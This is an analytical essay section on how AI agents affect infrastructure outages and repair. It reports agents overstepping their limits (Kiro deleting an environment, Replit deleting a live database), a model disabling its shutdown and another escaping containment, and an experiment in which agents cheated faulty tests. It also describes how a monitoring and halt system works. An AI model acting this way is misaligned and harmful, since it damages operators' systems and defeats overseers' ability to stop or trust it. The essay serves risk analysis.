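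When AI only gives advice, a person still makes the decision in theory, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people may start to approve whatever the AI suggests. With an agent, the user sets only the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, which makes its actions harder to predict.

In the published examples from power companies, AI mostly advises staff. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a generative AI program that searches and summarises reports of equipment outages. Staff at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in the same state, use a language model to find technical documents. In December 2025 cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries issued joint guidance on AI in the computers that control physical equipment. They advised against using language models to make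 safety decisions in these systems and recommended that people be able to intervene.

Some industrial sites let AI act within narrow limits. Google has allowed an AI system to adjust the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. A separate local system checks each new setting against the operators' limits, and the operators can switch the AI off. In 2022 the Japanese firms Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Both systems could only adjust the equipment they controlled.

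Agents have more freedom in cloud computing, where firms rent out computers and software over the internet. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes agents that help small teams find the causes of faults and speed up patching. Many of these agents can change live software.

An AI limited to an advisory role can still cause harm. Before the 2003 blackout in North America, alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working for more than an hour without anyone there noticing. The operators trusted their screens, which showed no new alarms, and discounted telephone warnings from neighbouring grids. A language model that wrongly reported normal conditions could mislead operators in the same way.

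### Outages traced to AI agents

The best-documented outage involving an agent happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report, an Amazon coding agent called Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The change took down a service in parts of mainland China for 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

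Amazon blamed user error and said that wrongly configured access could have caused the same problem with any tool. The outage affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon denied the newspaper's report of a second outage, but started requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, the company also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless users change that setting.

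Amazon's account and the newspaper's are compatible. A person gave the agent too much access, and the agent used it to do something that a cautious engineer would probably have avoided. Something similar happened in July 2025, when an agent made by the software firm Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. The customer recovered the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

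These accidents are tiny compared with the CrowdStrike fault, but Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects many more. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to correct errors. Agents make such systems faster and less predictable. Jackson cites earlier scenarios for AI incidents that cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, and judges that all of them fall well below a national catastrophe. But those scenarios rely on analogies with past accidents and disasters, so they cannot rule out accidents worse than any on record.

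A series of outages in November 2026 is much weaker evidence about agents. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, lists nine between 12 and 17 November, including failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency and a fault that grounded flights across the United States. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by attackers. They describe only an indirect connection with AI, in which AI tools are finding security flaws faster, organisations are rushing to patch them, and hurried patches can cause faults.

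Bank executives reportedly told Congress that such patches caused the outages. Hochstein found explicit reports of patching only for the outage at the National Security Agency. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, also thought the outages were probably unconnected. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

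### One agent in several separate systems

Agents could raise the upper bound by joining systems that engineers have kept physically apart. A direct-current link can stop a cascade from spreading between two grids, but it can't stop an agent from sending commands to both. This could cause a record blackout only if the same agent, or copies of the same model, had permission to switch equipment in several grids, a fault led to harmful commands being sent to all of them, and nothing in those grids blocked the commands in time.

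Suppose four grids each use a different agent, and each agent has an independent 1% chance per year of blacking out its grid. The chance that all four grids suffer such a blackout in the same year is

0.01⁴ = 1 in 100 million

If one agent runs all four grids and any fault affects them all, the chance that all four black out in a given year is 1 in 100. The average number of grid blackouts is 0.04 a year whether or not the grids share an agent, so a company that looked only at average losses would see no reason to avoid sharing one.

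The grids' owners might not know that they shared a model. Reed and colleagues point out that a model's developer understands its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the customers have the opposite problem. Other firms often adapt the model before it reaches the customers. Two utilities could buy different products that rely on the same model and receive the same faulty update.

Agents could also disturb a grid without access to its control room. Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. About 430,000 electric cars charging at 7 kilowatts each would draw that much. If agents in all those cars reacted to the same price and started charging in the same second, they could use up the reserve. To prevent such surges, Britain makes home chargers wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes. Spread over ten minutes, the same increase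 would average 5 megawatts per second.

Experiments also provide evidence that agents copy each other's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or violate its instructions by writing code that passed the test.

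When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests was accepted. The record then had a much larger effect, as these results from several of the experiments show.

| What the shared record showed | Share of agents that cheated |
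|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Each network also contained 64 planted honest agents. When these posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

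An agent working on a power grid might cheat by altering the simulation meant to test new relay settings so that the settings are approved. If other operators' agents could read its work, they might do the same, and grids that are not electrically connected would then share a weakness. Rejecting the first bad change would not prevent this if other agents could still see it.

However, Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. The effect also varied by task and model. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Using several models would therefore probably slow the spread of cheating, for much the same reason that it makes trading agents less likely to fail together.

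Operators have little to gain from giving one agent access to several grids, and this is the best reason to doubt that one agent could black out several. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, and for most control room work those would cover one grid at most. The Kiro outage shows that people do not always set permissions correctly, but utilities also use different equipment, so many commands that work in one grid would do nothing in another.

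Relays would also protect equipment from many bad commands. They would not stop an agent from switching off healthy lines, which could black out a very large area. But if the equipment survived, the blackout could be short, as India's was. An agent that could also change the relay settings would be more dangerous, because it could remove the protection that makes a quick restart possible.

### Failures that keep acting

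A fallen power line does no further damage while crews repair it, but a faulty agent might keep switching equipment off. If D items are out of service, crews restore r of them per hour and the agent disables a per hour, then

repair time = D / (r − a)

If 1,000 substations are out and crews restore 50 an hour, repair takes 20 hours without interference. It takes 100 hours if an agent disables 40 an hour, and it never finishes if the agent disables 50. To prevent full repair, an agent would have to keep going when people tried to stop it, keep its access to the equipment, and do damage at least as fast as crews could undo it.

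There is evidence for the first of these conditions. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research warned AI models that their computer would shut down during a task and told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. OpenAI has since reported that models built to work for long periods keep trying where earlier ones gave up. In one test, a model spent an hour getting around a restriction to finish its task. The company concluded that checking each action separately is no longer enough, because a series of steps that each look harmless can produce an unwanted result.

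Attempts to stop an agent can also fail for ordinary reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them got past the limits on its internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. The delay came from that failure and is not evidence that the model resisted.

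OpenAI's pause in training its latest models was its second in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company said it would resume only when it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Training restarted in October.

In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

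1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can order a halt.
2. It sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the computers that run the model check its status and refuse.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because those computers briefly store recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it works again.

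The table compares the new system with the September failure and with a rule OpenAI announced in August, as described by Fortune (2026).

| Step | August rule | September failure | Control Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes of detection | Within 15 minutes | Depends on the monitoring |
| Human response | Up to 30 more minutes | 3 minutes | Not always needed |
| Halt | Immediate | About 2.5 hours | Up to 35 seconds |

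If a 35-second halt had followed the September alert and response, the model would have stopped after about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Most of those 19 minutes would have passed before anyone noticed the problem.

A halt that takes 35 seconds would be too slow to prevent some blackouts, even if the decision to halt were instant. The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed 27 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected. The halt could still protect the repair work, because a stopped agent can't disable what crews have restored. But it would not reverse commands the agent had already sent, and programs it had left running elsewhere might continue. Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research jobs. The company says it has separate ways to shut down the models it offers to customers, but none of these would stop another developer's model on a utility's own computers.

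Refusing every request when the halt system fails is safe for research, where the worst result is lost work. In a grid that relied on an agent to balance supply and demand, refusing every request could itself cause a blackout. Such a grid would need a simpler controller that could take over immediately.

Crews have restored power against active opposition. In December 2015 attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies, cut off about 225,000 customers and damaged the equipment used for remote switching. The companies sent people to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. An agent working against its operators would also count as an attack, but the same remedy would work against a faulty agent, because disconnecting a substation from the network reduces *a* in the formula to zero. The Ukrainian companies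 could restore power by hand because their substations still had manual switches and their staff knew how to use them.

### Repair that depends on AI

If repair crews lose the skills to work quickly without AI, an accident that disables the AI they depend on could last longer, even if no agent ever misbehaves.

The averages could look good while this danger grew. Suppose ten engineers restore a company's network in 10 hours. With AI agents, three engineers can do it in 2 hours, so the company cuts the other seven jobs. Without the agents, those three would need about 33 hours, assuming the work divides evenly. If the agents are unavailable in one outage out of twenty, the average repair time is

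0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 33 = 3.6 hours

The average has fallen by almost two-thirds, but the longest repair takes more than three times as long as before.

AI services can fail for as long as a large blackout lasts. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026) records that customers could not start new runs of OpenAI's workplace agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes. Haranas lists OpenAI among the organisations affected by Microsoft's outage that month, and Hochstein's list of failures that week includes one at Anthropic. These reports show that a company could lose its cloud services and its AI agents in the same week, when it most needed the agents for repairs, though they do not show that one failure caused another.

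Companies have lost their repair tools in an accident before. When a configuration error took Facebook offline in 2021, it also disabled the internal systems that engineers normally used to investigate outages, so they had to go to the data centres in person. A widespread blackout could also make AI services unavailable, because data centres' backup generators need fuel deliveries if the power stays off for days, and a control room can't reach a distant AI service if its telecommunications have failed.

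Evidence that people lose skills comes mainly from other fields. A study published in 2025 followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Grid operators could be at greater risk, because they rarely get to practise restarting a real grid.

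North American reliability rules do require annual restoration training for operators and a test of each black-start power station at least every three years. A utility can also keep a copy of an AI model on its own computers, buy from a second supplier, and make staff complete some drills without AI. These precautions are cheap compared with a long blackout, but they are easy to cut during quiet years, when the AI seems to work perfectly. Dependence on AI is the most plausible of the three dangers, because it needs only ordinary cost-cutting and an outage at a bad time.

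### Faster detection, restoration and patching

The best measured improvements in restoring power come from automation simpler than an AI agent. Some American utilities have switches that locate a fault on a local line, isolate the damaged part and reconnect other customers by another route. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that such systems had cut the number of customers affected by an outage by up to 45%, and the customer-minutes lost by up to 51%. The utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, estimated that its switches had helped it finish restoring power up to 17 hours sooner after a storm in July 2012.

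These systems draw electricity from a neighbouring line, so they cannot help when the whole grid is dead. They reduce the harm from common outages without lowering the upper bound. AI could help more with a black start, the process of restarting a dead grid, by working out which stations and customers to reconnect first. In Spain, operators faced failed restarts and solar plants they could not control, and a program that tested thousands of possible sequences might have avoided some of the failures.

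The evidence for this still comes mostly from simulations. RTE, the French grid operator, has run contests in which AI agents try to keep a simulated grid working while lines fail. In a 2021 contest, agents also had to warn a human operator when they expected trouble, a useful skill for a system that might later act on its own.

Results for software are more direct. Meta reported in 2024 that an AI tool had pointed to the right cause at the start of 42% of investigations. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and fixed 43 of them, averaging 45 minutes per patch. Current models are much more capable, so these figures probably understate what AI can now do. But the November outages suggested that faster patching helps only if companies also have time to test the patches.

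How much AI can shorten a repair depends on what takes the time. If it speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, then

new repair time = old repair time × (1 − s + s/k)

If diagnosis and planning take up 80% of the time needed to fix a software fault, and AI makes them ten times faster, the repair takes 28% as long as before. If they take up only 5% of the time needed to rebuild a grid after a hurricane, the same speedup means the repair still takes 95.5% as long. Most of the recovery time after the CrowdStrike fault also went on repairing computers by hand, and an agent running on one of those computers would have crashed with it.

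AI will therefore shorten many outages that are already short. It can do less about long ones, at least until robots can put up power lines and factories can build transformers much faster.

### What agents cannot change

A reactor's fuel contains a fixed amount of radioactive material at any moment, and no agent can make it release more than that. Software also cannot stop the fuel from giving off heat after the reactor shuts down or make caesium decay faster. An agent could still affect how much escapes, because it could turn a minor fault into a meltdown by turning off the cooling or misleading operators about the temperature. But even with the worst possible decisions, the Chernobyl reactor could not have released more than about five times as much caesium as it did.

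Premise 4 of the bounding argument, that AI agents leave the limits in place, holds for limits of this kind. It is less certain for the separation between grids, which an agent with access to both sides could bypass, and least certain for repair. So far agents have caused only short outages that people could fix, and few agents can act on physical equipment. Whether repair continues to limit harm will depend on whether utilities keep manual switches in their substations, and staff who can use them, after agents have made both seem unnecessary.
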